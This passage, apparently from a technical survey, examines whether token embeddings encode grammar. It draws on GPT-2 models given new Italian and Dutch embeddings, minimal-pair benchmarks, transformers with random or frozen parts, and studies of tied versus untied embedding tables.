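2. The model's output follows Italian and Dutch rules that English lacks.
3. Only the embeddings changed.
4. The embeddings therefore contain syntactic features of the tokens.

This is plausible because embeddings that encoded only meaning would have produced different sentences. If the vector for each Italian word were an exact copy of the vector for its English translation, the model would write English with Italian words. It would write "arabo vocabolo" (Arabic word) and "suo nome" (his name), since the English layers would hardly ever put "the" before a copy of "his". It actually wrote "vocabolo arabo" and "il suo nome", so the new vectors must differ from those of their translations in ways that affect word order and articles.

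The new embeddings can account for the whole change in GPT-2's output without containing the grammatical rules, because the frozen layers may still do most of the grammatical processing. Similarly, typing different numbers into a calculator changes the answer, but the calculator still does the arithmetic.

"Il suo nome" shows how this could happen. English adjectives come between an article and a noun, as in "the old name". If the vector for "suo" resembles an adjective's in the respects that matter to the layers, they can process "il suo nome" in the same way as "the old name". The embedding then supplies the word class of "suo", and the layers supply the order. (Italian possessives do behave much like adjectives, so this would be a good solution for training to find.)

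English does have some of these word orders, but it doesn't use them regularly with ordinary words. It puts adjectives after nouns or pronouns in "attorney general" and "something strange", and a participle after its object in "I have nothing planned". "For my mother to help" has the same word order as the Dutch "om mijn moeder te helpen", though it means something different. The layers may have learned to handle these orders from English text, in which case the new embeddings only need to make the layers use them more often.

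De Vries and Nissim also attribute part of the method's success to the layers, which they call "at least partially language-independent", and say that it works because the three languages have similar syntax. They see their conclusion about the embeddings as confirming an earlier study of BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, in which de Vries and colleagues trained classifiers on each layer. Based on that study, de Vries suggests as a rule of thumb that the embeddings and the layers about two-thirds of the way up may be the most informative. The generated sentences add to that result because they depend on the information the model uses, not only on what a classifier can extract.

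The sentences support a modest version of the conclusion, that the vectors contain information about which kinds of words a token goes with. Because GPT-2 uses the same embedding table for input and output, that information might matter when the model reads "suo", when it scores "suo" as a possible next token, or both. To measure how much the layers contribute, experiments would have to change the layers too, for instance by freezing random layers.

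### Likely neighbours or a rule of agreement

The evidence on gender is mixed. Four feminine nouns in the Italian sentences have words beside them that agree in gender: "la prima parte", "la mia insoddisfazione", "della sua attività" and "della colonna sonora". GPT-2 gets the only longer-distance agreement wrong, using the masculine "distribuito" with "parte" when three words separate them.

The embeddings may record which words tend to occur together, without a general rule that words agree with their noun. The article and possessive come first, so after "la mia" the model only needs a noun that often follows those words in Italian text, which will be feminine. To write "distribuita", it has to keep track of the gender of "parte" across "del film venne", while the nearest words make "distribuito" more likely. The odd ending "boos op mij te wachten" also fits this explanation, since each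 part is normal Dutch.

Five phrases can suggest such a reading but can't establish it. The verb test by Artetxe and colleagues offers some support, since models with relearned English embeddings did much worse when a relative clause separated the subject and verb. But that test was about grammatical number, and it used BERT-style models trained on much less text.

Gender may be harder still. English participles don't agree with nouns, so predicting English text didn't require the frozen layers to carry a noun's gender forward to a participle. It did require them to track whether a person is "he" or "she", so they may contain a mechanism that Italian embeddings could use, but the printed sentences give no evidence of this.

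"Om mijn moeder te helpen" counts against the reading, because "te" depends on "om" and two other words separate them. English has the matching pattern "for … to", so the adapted model may get dependencies between separated words right when English has similar ones. If so, it should do better on the number of Italian verbs than on the gender of participles, since English verbs also mark number.

### What the human judges thought

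De Vries and Nissim call the printed sentences a selection. They don't explain how they chose them or report how often each kind of mistake occurred, so we can't infer a success rate from the two correct sentences out of six. Their human ratings cover far more text, but the judges rated how human a sentence seemed rather than its grammar.

The judges, 24 native speakers of Italian and 15 of Dutch, read one text at a time and answered whether a human could have written it. They answered by clicking anywhere on a bar between "no" and "yes", and they knew that some of the texts came from a machine. For each language, they rated sentences from four sources:

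- the small model with only new embeddings
- the small model after further training of all its layers
- the medium model with only new embeddings
- human writers

The Italian judges also rated GePpeTto, the Italian model trained from scratch. Each source contributed 100 sentences, and three to five people judged each sentence.

| | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Judges (median age) | 24 (46) | 15 (27) |
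| Sentences | 500 | 400 |
| Judgements | 1,950 | 1,550 |
| Small model, new embeddings only, compared with human text | lower (p < 0.005) | lower (p < 0.001) |
| Small model, further trained, compared with human text | no significant difference | lower (p < 0.001) |
| Small model, further trained, compared with new embeddings only | no significant difference | higher (p < 0.001) |

In Italian, the further-trained model was not significantly better than GePpeTto either, but the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. It used 100 sentences per model, and the scores varied a lot because many clicks were at the ends or in the middle of the bar. In Dutch, the small and medium models with only new embeddings did not differ significantly from each other.

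Further training clearly helped more in Dutch, where perplexity also fell more. The printed mistakes suggest that this is because the position of a Dutch verb depends on the kind of clause and on what comes first in it, which the layers have to compute from several tokens. Much of what distinguishes the Italian sentences from English is in short phrases such as "il suo nome", where new embeddings might be enough.

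There are other explanations. Further training also improves a model's choice of words and topics, and a reader may judge a grammatical sentence to be machine-written because it makes no sense. The two groups of judges also differed in age, and de Vries and Nissim leave open whether demographic or cultural differences played a part. Counting the grammatical mistakes in the 100 rated sentences from each model would have been an easy way to find out more.

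### Minimal pairs as a stronger test

Even a full count of mistakes would have weaknesses. A model can make few mistakes because it rarely produces difficult constructions, and random sampling sometimes picks a form to which the model gives a low probability. To get more varied text, de Vries and Nissim generated the rated sentences at a sampling temperature of 3.0, which makes likely tokens less dominant. If the six printed sentences were generated at the same temperature, "di la" could have appeared by chance even if the model gives "della" a higher probability.

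A minimal pair avoids both problems. It consists of two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, one correct and one not. The model doesn't write anything. The researcher calculates the probability that the model gives each sentence, by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens:

log P(w₁ … wₙ) = Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

The model passes if the correct sentence gets the higher total, and guessing gives 50%. In *BLiMP*, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs this way and tested models including the original GPT-2. The best models were reliable on agreement but did poorly on some subtler rules, such as where words like "ever" can occur.

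Pairs based on the mistakes in the six sentences could look like this:

| What the pair tests | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Participle, no other noun in between | La parte venne distribuita | La parte venne distribuito |
| Participle, masculine noun in between | La parte del film venne distribuita | La parte del film venne distribuito |
| Participle, feminine noun in between | Il trailer della serie venne distribuito | Il trailer della serie venne distribuita |
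| Merged article | il motivo della mia scelta | il motivo di la mia scelta |
| Dutch verb after an opening word | Gisteren belde mijn moeder | Gisteren mijn moeder belde |
| Dutch verb in a subordinate clause | dat mensen boos zijn | dat mensen zijn boos |

The three pairs with participles would distinguish between the two explanations of "distribuito". A model that defaults to the masculine would fail both pairs about "la parte" and pass the one about "il trailer". A model that matches the participle to the nearest noun would pass only the pair with no other noun between the subject and the participle. The pair with the merged article is harder to interpret, because "di la" is probably one token longer than "della", and each extra token tends to lower a sentence's total probability.

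*Tabula nearly rasa* (2019) tested whether three models trained on Italian text could match an article's gender to a word that didn't directly follow it. The models had to choose between "il" and "la" in phrases such as "la congeniale candidata" (the congenial candidate), where the adjective has the same form for both genders. They scored between 79.2% and 97.4% on about 15,000 pairs. In a smaller test, an adverb separated the article from an adjective that did show gender, and the models scored about 99%. This test excluded every combination of adverb and adjective that occurred in the training text. The exclusion helps distinguish a learned rule from knowledge of which words tend to appear together, because the models can't have memorised phrases that weren't in their training text.

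Larger collections now exist for both languages. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) has 128,321 sentence pairs in 101 languages and covers gender agreement between participles and their subjects, the rule that "distribuito" breaks. According to *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), these pairs are fairly simple, and models with 125 million parameters, about the size of the small GPT-2, average 95.8% across European languages. If English GPT-2 with Italian embeddings scored far lower, its size would not be the reason. Sentences are much harder when the related words are farther apart. Some models scored as low as 17% on difficult Japanese constructions, so they usually preferred the incorrect sentence, as a model that always matched the nearest noun would.

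*BLiMP-IT* (Barbini, Piccini Bianchessi and colleagues, 2025) covers only Italian and is planned to include 78 constructions, among them determiner-noun agreement. At the time of the paper, it had 2,899 minimal pairs for 18 of these constructions, each checked by at least two experts. In early tests of small models trained on about as much Italian as a child encounters, strong results on standard measures did not guarantee equally strong results on minimal pairs. The perplexity of GPT-2 with Italian embeddings may therefore be a poor measure of its grammar.

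*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) warns against using language models to filter test pairs. It examined 756 pairs from the Dutch benchmark BLiMP-NL, with ratings from native speakers. The models used as a filter flagged 50 pairs as doubtful even though the human ratings supported them. Those 50 were 13.4 points harder for the tested models than the supported pairs that the filter accepted. The effect on the overall score was small because the filter flagged few pairs, but filtering could remove the items that a test of distant agreement needs.

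De Vries and Nissim published their models, so anyone can run these pairs on them. The most useful test would compare GPT-2 with only new embeddings, the same model after further training, and GePpeTto, scoring each construction and distance separately. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) makes a similar comparison for Romanian, using 50 constructions to test both existing models and models trained from scratch. If GPT-2 with only new embeddings matched GePpeTto when the agreeing words were adjacent but fell behind as the distance grew, that would support the interpretation based on likely neighbours. If further training then closed the gap, the layers probably had to learn the missing grammar.

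## Training only the embeddings, and training everything else

The Italian sentences from GPT-2 don't show how much of their grammar came from its English layers. Random layers contain nothing learned from any language, so a model that combines them with trained embeddings shows what embeddings can do without trained layers. Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained such models on English in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*. Other researchers have frozen the embeddings and trained everything else, which shows how well a model can do when it can't store anything in the embeddings.

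### Random layers with trained embeddings

Zhong and Andreas built small transformers of the GPT-2 design, filled the layers with random numbers and never changed them. They trained only the input side, E, and the output matrix, U. If F stands for the weights of the transformer layers, the two kinds of training they compared are:

Full training: minimise over E, F and U the sum Σ −log p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁ … xₙ; E, F, U)

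Embedding-only training: minimise the same sum over E and U, with F fixed at its random start

E and U are separate tables here, unlike in GPT-2 itself. E also includes a trained vector for each position in the text.

The training text was TinyStories, with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. With 512 numbers per vector, the random model reached a loss of 2.64 (a perplexity of about 14), compared with 1.35 (about 4) for full training. A fully trained model with only 32 numbers per vector did about as well as the 512-number random model.

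The small model has about 0.7 million parameters, of which 640,000 are in its two tables (2 × 10,000 × 32). Its layers contain only about 25,000 weights if there are two layers, or 50,000 if there are four, but training those weights made up for tables one-sixteenth as wide.

Zhong and Andreas also gave the random model the start of a story about a boy called Max, who builds a tower of blocks. In the two continuations they print, "Max" has the correct "was" nine times, as in "Max was very proud of himself for being so helpful", and a plural verb twice, as in "Max were happy that Max learned that sharing is caring". The sentence before "Max were happy" is "Max played together all day", so the model may have been following a pattern that is normal in stories about two friends.

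They describe the text as largely grammatical, which is fair for adjacent words but less so over longer stretches. Some strings aren't sentences at all ("Max to play with Max and Max"), and one opening quotation mark has no closing mark.

A model without layers could still often get neighbouring tokens right. The direct route from E to U could record which tokens tend to follow which, so the model would often write "Max was" too. But it couldn't keep a story about Max and his tower going, because it would have access only to the last token. The random layers therefore contribute something, and a comparison with a layerless model would show how much.

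### Subspace selection

Random layers compute a fixed, complicated function of their input. Training can change only which vectors go in and how the output matrix turns the results into predictions. Zhong and Andreas argue that training moves the embeddings into a small part of the space where the random layers already compute something useful. They call this subspace selection.

To test this, they measured how much of the variation among a model's vectors lay along its ten main directions. If the variation were spread evenly over 512 dimensions, ten directions would account for 2% of it. In four-layer language models, they accounted for 43.0% at the embedding stage with random layers and 29.5% with full training. After the last layer, the figures were 31.7% and 17.6%. In the model with random layers, the ten individual numbers in the vectors that varied most accounted for about 3%, so the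 main directions are mixtures of many numbers.

Another test measured how well random transformers could imitate the outputs of other small networks. Errors rose sharply as the width of the imitated network increased from 12 to 32. This suggests that training the embeddings can make random layers perform only fairly low-dimensional computations, and modeling English evidently requires higher-dimensional ones.

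Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, attribute the narrow subspace to a known weakness of deep random networks. Each random layer tends to make the vectors of different tokens more alike, until the next layer can barely distinguish them. The covariance between different tokens' vectors rose from 0.002 in a two-layer random transformer to 0.054 in a 32-layer one. Accuracy at adding ten-digit numbers fell from 100% with two layers to 23.5% with eight. This weakness probably also explains why Zhong and Andreas got better stories from two random layers than from four. It is less clear that this weakness explains the concentration of the embeddings, which are the most concentrated vectors and haven't passed through any layer yet.

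### How much embeddings can store

Zhong and Andreas also tested memorization. They assigned a random number from 1 to 512 to each of 262,144 pairs of tokens and trained two-layer models to reproduce the list. Each number contains 9 bits of information, since 2⁹ = 512. The fully trained model got 80.5% of the answers right and the random model got 4.5%. The fully trained model stored 2.88 bits per trained parameter, compared with 0.41 for the random model.

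The low score doesn't rule out that embeddings store grammar, because this test is harder than storing word classes. Each answer belonged to a pair of tokens, and a pair has no row of its own in the embedding matrix. Word class and gender belong to single words, and recording one of ten word classes for a token takes only 3.3 bits, for which the token has a whole row of numbers. The score is more relevant to idioms and other combinations that a model has to learn one by one.

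### What the random-layer experiment leaves open

The experiment shows that a model can write largely grammatical simple English without trained layers. This weakens any argument that correct short phrases, including the Italian ones GPT-2 produced with frozen English layers, must come from what the layers have learned. But it doesn't show that the grammar was in the token embeddings, because Zhong and Andreas also trained the position vectors and the output matrix.

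For four artificial tasks, they also trained some of these parts without the others:

| Task | Output matrix only | Token and position vectors only | Token vectors and output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, new sums | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100% |
| Finding an item in a list | 17.7% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 27.3% | 100% | 48.5% |
| Checking brackets | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

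Training all three parts gave 100% on every task. No single part was enough for all four tasks, and the position vectors were important only for adding long numbers, where the model has to line up the digits. The paper does not repeat the comparison for TinyStories. Word order also depends on position, so the trained position vectors may have helped with the stories, but these results don't show how much.

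Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, tested models with random layers on a task that depends on relations between words. They trained GPT-2-style models of four sizes on Wikipedia text, then had them answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" by marking the right words in a sentence. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with the correct answer. The models scored 24 to 26 with random layers and trained token embeddings, 36 to 45 with frozen layers trained on Wikipedia, and 45 to 66 with everything trained on the task.

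A further test froze every token embedding except that of the separator between question and sentence. For the largest model, the results were:

| | Random layers | Layers trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Only the separator's embedding trained | 28.0 | 31.6 |
| All token embeddings trained | 26.1 | 44.7 |

Training all the embeddings raised the score by 13 points when the layers had been trained on text, but had no effect when the layers were random. A token's embedding is the same in every sentence, so only the layers can compute the token's role in a particular sentence, and better embeddings help little if the layers can't do that.

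Not every part of a layer has to be trained for this. Dong and colleagues froze only the weights that determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones (the query and key weights) and trained the rest. Perplexity on educational web text rose only from about 21 to 24, compared with 59 when they replaced attention with a random pattern that was the same for every input. With only the query and key weights frozen, training can still change the vectors that enter them, and so influence which tokens attend to which.

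### Character images and random noise as embeddings

In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov froze the embeddings and trained the rest of the model. To make the embeddings, he drew each token as a black-and-white picture, with its characters side by side, and shrank it to a square (32 by 32 pixels, for example, which gives 1,024 numbers). He then applied principal component analysis, which re-expresses the numbers along their main directions of variation, and scaled all the vectors to the same length. The largest models had half a billion parameters and learned from about 9 billion tokens of text in English and either Russian or Chinese.

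The loss curves were nearly identical with frozen picture embeddings and with ordinary trainable embeddings. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, one frozen model scored 22.3% and its trainable counterpart 11.4%. Bochkov concludes that trainable embeddings suffer from "representational interference" because they have to record both the form of a token and its meaning.

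The MMLU scores are poor evidence for that. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing should score about 25% by guessing. Both models scored below that, and a score of 11% suggests a problem with the answer format or the scoring. Two other models with frozen pictures, which used the vocabulary of the commercial model Mistral Nemo, did even worse on many subjects. In astronomy they scored 8.0% and 5.1%, compared with 9.9% and 15.2% for the half-billion-parameter models with trainable embeddings.

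In the vocabularies that Bochkov designed, an English token averages about two characters, compared with four in GPT-2's. A two-letter fragment doesn't have a word class, so a model using such tokens has to assemble words in its layers even if its embeddings are trained. The similar loss curves are therefore weak evidence of what happens when most tokens are whole words.

Pictures also contain some information about grammar. "Walked" and "talked" look alike at the end, and so do many English plurals. To remove these clues, Bochkov replaced the pictures with random black and white pixels. The model still learned, but took 5 to 10 times as long. Losing the resemblances between pictures may explain the slowdown, though their value probably depends on the script. *Full Glyph Images Beat Token Embeddings* (2026) found that pictures of characters helped in Chinese, but the advantage did not carry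 over directly to English. Many Chinese characters share components that hint at their meaning, whereas the letters in an English word show little more than its spelling.

### Sixteen bits per token

A much larger experiment avoids most of these problems. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (Bochkov, 2026) used an existing vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and wrote each token's number in binary with 16 digits. Token 5, for example, becomes 1, 0, 1 and then thirteen zeros, with the least significant digit first. Repeating the code 128 times gives a vector of 2,048 numbers, which never changes. An earlier paper, *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026), describes the same idea with 65,536 tokens, which is the number of possible 16-digit binary codes.

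He trained one model with a learned table and four with fixed codes, each with about 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training text:

| Test | Learned table | Four fixed-code models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.7% | 42.3–44.5% | near 0% |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 57.8% | 51.4–53.3% | 25% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 72.7% | 70.5–71.5% | 50% |
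| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 58.6% | 54.7–57.5% | 50% |
| MMLU | 25.3% | 24.7–26.1% | 25% |

MMLU is uninformative here as well, but the model with the learned table scored higher on the other four tests. The fixed-code models still did far better than guessing. They scored about as well as the learned model had halfway through training, when it had seen 48 billion tokens and scored 43.4% on LAMBADA and 54.2% on HellaSwag. By that measure, fixed codes at least doubled the amount of text needed to reach the same scores, a much smaller increase than the pixel noise seemed to cause in the earlier models.

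The four fixed versions help explain the gap. Scrambling the codes made little difference, so the models were not relying on any order in the token numbers, which often reflect how frequent a token is. Adding an extra layer, which restored two-thirds of the parameters lost with the table, brought the LAMBADA score only to 42.9%, while scaling the codes to the typical size of new embeddings brought it to 44.5%. Part of the disadvantage therefore came from the scale of the codes rather than the absence of learned content.

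Bochkov trained each large model only once. In a smaller study with three runs per design, the fixed codes had slightly lower perplexity than the learned tables (2.36 against 2.44). That difference is about 3%, while runs of the same design differed by nearly 5%, so it may well be chance. None of the benchmarks isolates grammar. Since several of the large models are public, testing them on minimal pairs could show whether the learned table helps with agreement or mainly with knowledge about words.

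### When freezing costs little

How much freezing the embeddings harms performance also depends on how the rest of the model learns. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, froze the embeddings of GPT-style models at their random starting values and varied the width from 128 to 2,048. They compared two rules for adjusting learning rates and initial weights as a model gets wider. The standard rule makes embeddings learn more slowly in wider models, while maximal update keeps their learning rate constant.

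Under the standard rule, wide models reached about the same loss whether their embeddings were frozen or trained. Under maximal update, freezing the embeddings led to a much higher loss, and the gap narrowed in wider models but didn't close. Freezing also made training unstable, so the gap may partly reflect difficulties in training rather than missing information about words. Kalra and Barkeshli were surprised that the later layers did not fully compensate for random embeddings. They ran each setting only once.

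Width may help because random vectors with more dimensions are closer to perpendicular, which makes tokens easier to tell apart. The typical cosine between two random vectors is about 1/√n, or 0.09 at a width of 128 and 0.02 at 2,048. Once the layers can identify a token reliably, they can learn its properties, such as that it is a plural noun. Probing the vectors just above the frozen embeddings could test whether the first layer learns such properties.

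Whether embeddings can hold grammar is therefore a separate question from whether a model needs to store it there. Models with random layers can produce mostly grammatical sentences when their embeddings and output matrix are trained, and trained layers can learn English from arbitrary codes. Neither result shows where an ordinary model keeps its grammar, because ordinary training changes the embeddings and the layers together. The learned table's better scores suggest that storing something in the embeddings is useful, but they don't show whether it is grammar or meaning. The models with fixed codes still had a learned vector for every token, in an output matrix of 100 million trained numbers.

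## Is it the input or the output that the vectors describe?

In a model with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2, the same vector represents a token in the input and determines that token's score when the model predicts what comes next. Any grammatical information in the vector could come from either use. Comparisons between models with one shared table and models with separate input and output tables suggest that the shared vectors mostly reflect prediction.

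### Two jobs for one table

In *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, Press and Wolf (2016) recommended tying for recurrent networks, the main type of language model before transformers. In one large network, tying lowered perplexity from 78.4 to 74.3 and cut the number of parameters from 66 million to 51 million. The reduction in parameters matters most in small models. In the Pythia series, the input and output embedding tables contain 73.4% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter model, but only 9.2% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

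Input and output don't always need the same vectors. "A" and "an" come after much the same words, so their output vectors can be similar. But different words follow them, so their input vectors have to differ for the model to write "apple" after "an" but not after "a".

Press and Wolf also worked out how each prediction changes the two tables. Write e for input vectors, u for output vectors, p(x) for the probability that the model gave token x, o for the actual next token and h for the last hidden vector. Training then moves the vectors in these directions:

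e(current token): u(o) − Σₓ p(x) · u(x), passed back through the layers

u(o): (1 − p(o)) · h

u(k), for every other token k: −p(k) · h

With tied embeddings, the input vectors e and the output vectors u are the same table, so each token's row receives the sum of its input and output updates. When the model is trained to predict the last word of "The bank raised its rates", the output vector of "rates" moves towards h and every other output vector moves slightly away from it. Training also changes the row for "its" so that h will be closer to the vector for "rates" next time. In a transformer, the rows for the earlier words change too, because attention draws on them. A token's row therefore gets an output update at every prediction, but an input update only when the token is in the text.

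This suggests that a shared table should look more like an output table. To check, Press and Wolf calculated the similarity of every pair of words in each table and correlated the results. In their large network, the shared table had a correlation of 0.77 with the output table of an untied model and 0.45 with its input table.

### Transformers with one table and with two

Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, made the same comparison for three pairs of transformers:

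- OLMo-1B, released in February 2024 with tied embeddings, and OLMo-1B-0724, an untied version from July 2024
- GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) and Pythia-2.8B (untied), which have similar designs and the same training text
- Qwen3-4B (tied) and Qwen3-8B (untied)

The vectors of separately trained models have different orientations, and the raw cosines between the tables were close to zero. Lopardo and colleagues therefore fitted a map from one table to the other before comparing each token's two vectors. They tried a map that can only rotate or reflect (Procrustes) and an unrestricted linear map (least squares). They also counted how many of a token's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both tables. The Qwen3 models have vectors of different sizes, so the neighbour count is the only comparison for them.

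| Tables compared | Cosine, rotation | Cosine, linear map | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo: tied and untied output | 0.669 | 0.719 | 73.3% |
| OLMo: tied and untied input | 0.420 | 0.525 | 49.6% |
| OLMo: untied input and output | 0.440 | 0.574 | 45.5% |
| GPT-Neo/Pythia: tied and untied output | 0.507 | 0.637 | 40.8% |
| GPT-Neo/Pythia: tied and untied input | 0.376 | 0.507 | 37.2% |
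| Pythia: untied input and output | 0.456 | 0.518 | 61.1% |
| Qwen3: tied and untied output | – | – | 71.0% |
| Qwen3: tied and untied input | – | – | 36.6% |
| Qwen3: untied input and output | – | – | 36.6% |

The shared table is closer to the output table in every pair, though only slightly for the neighbours in GPT-Neo and Pythia. The cosines for the linear map are inflated because a flexible map can partly fit even unrelated vectors. With 2,560 numbers per vector and the 36,938 tokens that GPT-Neo and Pythia share, random tables would score about √(2,560/36,938), or 0.26, on the tokens used for fitting. This raises both comparisons about equally, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

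The paired models also differ in ways other than tying. The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of the Dolma text collection, GPT-Neo and Pythia have different vocabularies, and the Qwen3 models differ in size. These differences probably lower the scores, but they can't easily explain why the shared table resembles the output table more than the input table, since the input and output tables come from the same untied model. Lopardo and colleagues also had only one training run per setting.

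Leftover randomness in the input table is a more serious alternative explanation. In the untied OLMo-1B, the input embeddings at step 20,000 still had an average cosine of 0.87 with their random starting values, compared with 0.56 for the output matrix. Squaring the cosine gives the share of a vector's squared length that lies along its starting direction, which is about 76% for the input and 31% for the output. That random part can't match anything in another model, so it lowers the input table's score regardless of what the rest of the table contains.

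The problem looks smaller for Pythia. By the end of training, the cosines in the one-billion-parameter version had fallen to 0.32 for the input and 0.21 for the output, so the starting values accounted for only about 10% and 4%. The larger Pythia model still shows the gap, so leftover randomness probably doesn't fully explain it, but it may have widened the gap for OLMo.

### How much the gradients explain

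Lopardo and colleagues attribute the resemblance to the strength of the output gradients early in training. The output gradient comes directly from the loss, while the input gradient has to pass back through every layer. They trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recorded both gradients for the first 1,000 steps. About 70% of the gradients' combined size came from the output side.

They then trained another tied model with the input gradients multiplied by five and compared both tied models with the untied OLMo after 10,000 steps. The stronger input gradients raised the shared table's cosine similarity with the untied input table from 0.216 to 0.222 and lowered its similarity with the untied output table from 0.384 to 0.369. Lopardo and colleagues call this causal evidence that the gradient imbalance produces the bias.

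The changes are in the predicted direction but tiny. If the gradients had otherwise kept their measured sizes, multiplying the input gradient by five would have raised its share from 30% to about 68%, yet the table still resembled the output far more than the input. The imbalance in gradient size therefore seems to explain only a small part of the bias. A shared table may have to resemble an output table because the model can't predict well without one, whereas its layers can adapt to unusual inputs. Bochkov's models fit that explanation, since they worked fairly well with fixed input codes and a learned output matrix.

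The change had no clear effect on grammatical accuracy. The two models scored 75.5% and 75.7% on BLiMP, a set of English minimal pairs from Warstadt and colleagues. Perplexity rose slightly, from 35.7 to 36.6.

### What the first layers receive

If a shared table is mainly an output table, it may give the first layers less useful input. Lopardo and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, a tool for estimating what a model would predict partway through its layers. The lens uses a linear map with an offset, trained separately for each layer, to convert that layer's vectors into a form the output matrix can score. The remaining difference between this estimate and the model's final prediction, measured in bits, indicates how hard the final prediction is to read from that layer.

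The difference was larger in the tied model of all three pairs, although one might expect it to be smaller because a tied model's input vectors already belong to the output table. At the input, the tied OLMo differed from its final prediction by about 9.2 bits and the untied one by 7.0. The difference was 17 bits for GPT-Neo (tied) and 7 for Pythia (untied), and 25 and 12 for the tied and untied Qwen3 models. In the last two pairs, the gap began to close around the tenth layer.

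At the input, the lens's predictions depend on little besides the current token's vector, so the OLMo result suggests that separate input embeddings contain more readily accessible information about what comes next. This agrees with Yao and Xu's derivation, in which the following tokens shape a token's input vector and the preceding tokens shape its output vector.

Tying also biases the direct route from input to output towards repeating the current token, because a vector usually has a high dot product with itself. Words seldom occur twice in a row, so the layers have to correct this bias. Press and Wolf gave a similar reason for not tying word2vec, which has no layers in between to correct it. On one test, tying lowered the correlation between word2vec's results and human ratings of word relatedness from 0.66 to 0.50.

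The larger gaps are less trustworthy. Measured in the usual direction, a lens that gave all of GPT-Neo's 50,257 tokens the same probability would be off by at most log₂ 50,257, or 15.6 bits. A result of 17 bits is higher than this maximum, which suggests that the lens had not finished training. Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that later layers may make up for a poor start, in which case the difference may not harm the model.

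### What this means for GPT-2 and BERT

GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) all have tied embeddings, so researchers who find grammar in these models' "input" embeddings may largely be describing what helps to predict a token. With De Vries and Nissim's Italian and Dutch embeddings, for example, "geni" may be close to "genes" because both are suitable predictions after similar contexts, however the layers process "geni" as input.

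The grammatical information a vector needs to encode depends on whether it is used for input or output. The Italian article "la" comes before feminine nouns, so a noun's output vector needs to reflect its gender for the model to predict it in the right places. Its input vector needs to reflect gender only if later words, such as adjectives or participles, have to agree with it. In English, both vectors need to reflect a noun's number, because "these" can come before "rates" and "are" can follow it.

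For tied models, Yao and Xu's formula weights the preceding and following tokens equally, because nearly every token in a text serves once as input and once as output. They found that the sum of the two distributions reproduced the main similarities among frequent tokens in Qwen2.5-3B. They did not report how well the distribution of preceding tokens reproduced these similarities on its own, so we can't tell whether the output side dominates in this model, as it did in OLMo.

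The OLMo results may not fully apply to the older models. De Vries and Nissim trained their new embeddings against layers that had already learned English, so the balance between the gradients may be different. BERT and RoBERTa predict hidden words from the context on both sides, but Lopardo and colleagues tested only models that predict the next token. The input and output roles also overlap. Even in the untied OLMo, a linear map from the input table to the output table reached a cosine of 0.574.

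Researchers who overlook the output matrix of an untied model could underestimate how much its static vectors encode. In a small recurrent network that Press and Wolf trained on Wikipedia text, similarities between output vectors had a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings of word relatedness, compared with 0.26 for input vectors.

### Which models share a table

Model families often tie embeddings only in their smaller versions. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) notes that Llama does this, while Gemma ties them at every size. The evidence that XLM-R ties its embeddings is indirect. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), which introduced the model, gives a parameter-count formula that includes one embedding table. For the base version, the formula gives about 277 million parameters, close to the reported 270 million, and a second table would add 192 million.

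| Model | Tables | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa | one | Lopardo and colleagues |
| XLM-R | probably one | parameter count |
| mT5 | two | design of T5 version 1.1, which it follows |
| Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B) | one | *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | two | *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* |
| Gemma | one | *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* |
| Qwen2.5-3B | one | Yao and Xu |
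| Qwen3, up to 4B | one | Lopardo and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 8B and above | two | Lopardo and colleagues |
| SmolLM2 | one | *Kronecker Embeddings* |
| OLMo 2, DeepSeek-V3 | two | *Kronecker Embeddings* |

A comparison of embeddings from mT5 and XLM-R therefore probably compares a separate input table with a shared one.

Tying also affects what counts as a high cosine similarity. *Representational Capacity* (2026) set a threshold for each of dozens of models at two standard deviations above the mean cosine between token embeddings. The threshold was 0.29 for the tied Llama 3.2 3B but only 0.055 for the untied Llama 3.1 8B, so a cosine of 0.2 between two words would be unusually high only in the second model. Nearly all models with a threshold above 0.2 were tied. Tying is not the only cause, since the tied Gemma 3 12B had a threshold of 0.086.

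*Kronecker Embeddings* found clusters of spelling variants in both tied and untied models, so these clusters can't be just a side effect of using one table for both input and output.

### An experiment that would separate the roles

To find out whether the grammatical information in the vectors comes from their input or output role, researchers could freeze the layers of an untied model and relearn its embedding tables on another language. One version would get a new input table, another a new output table, and a third both. The vocabulary would have to cover both languages from the start, because an English output table, for example, has no vectors for new Italian tokens.

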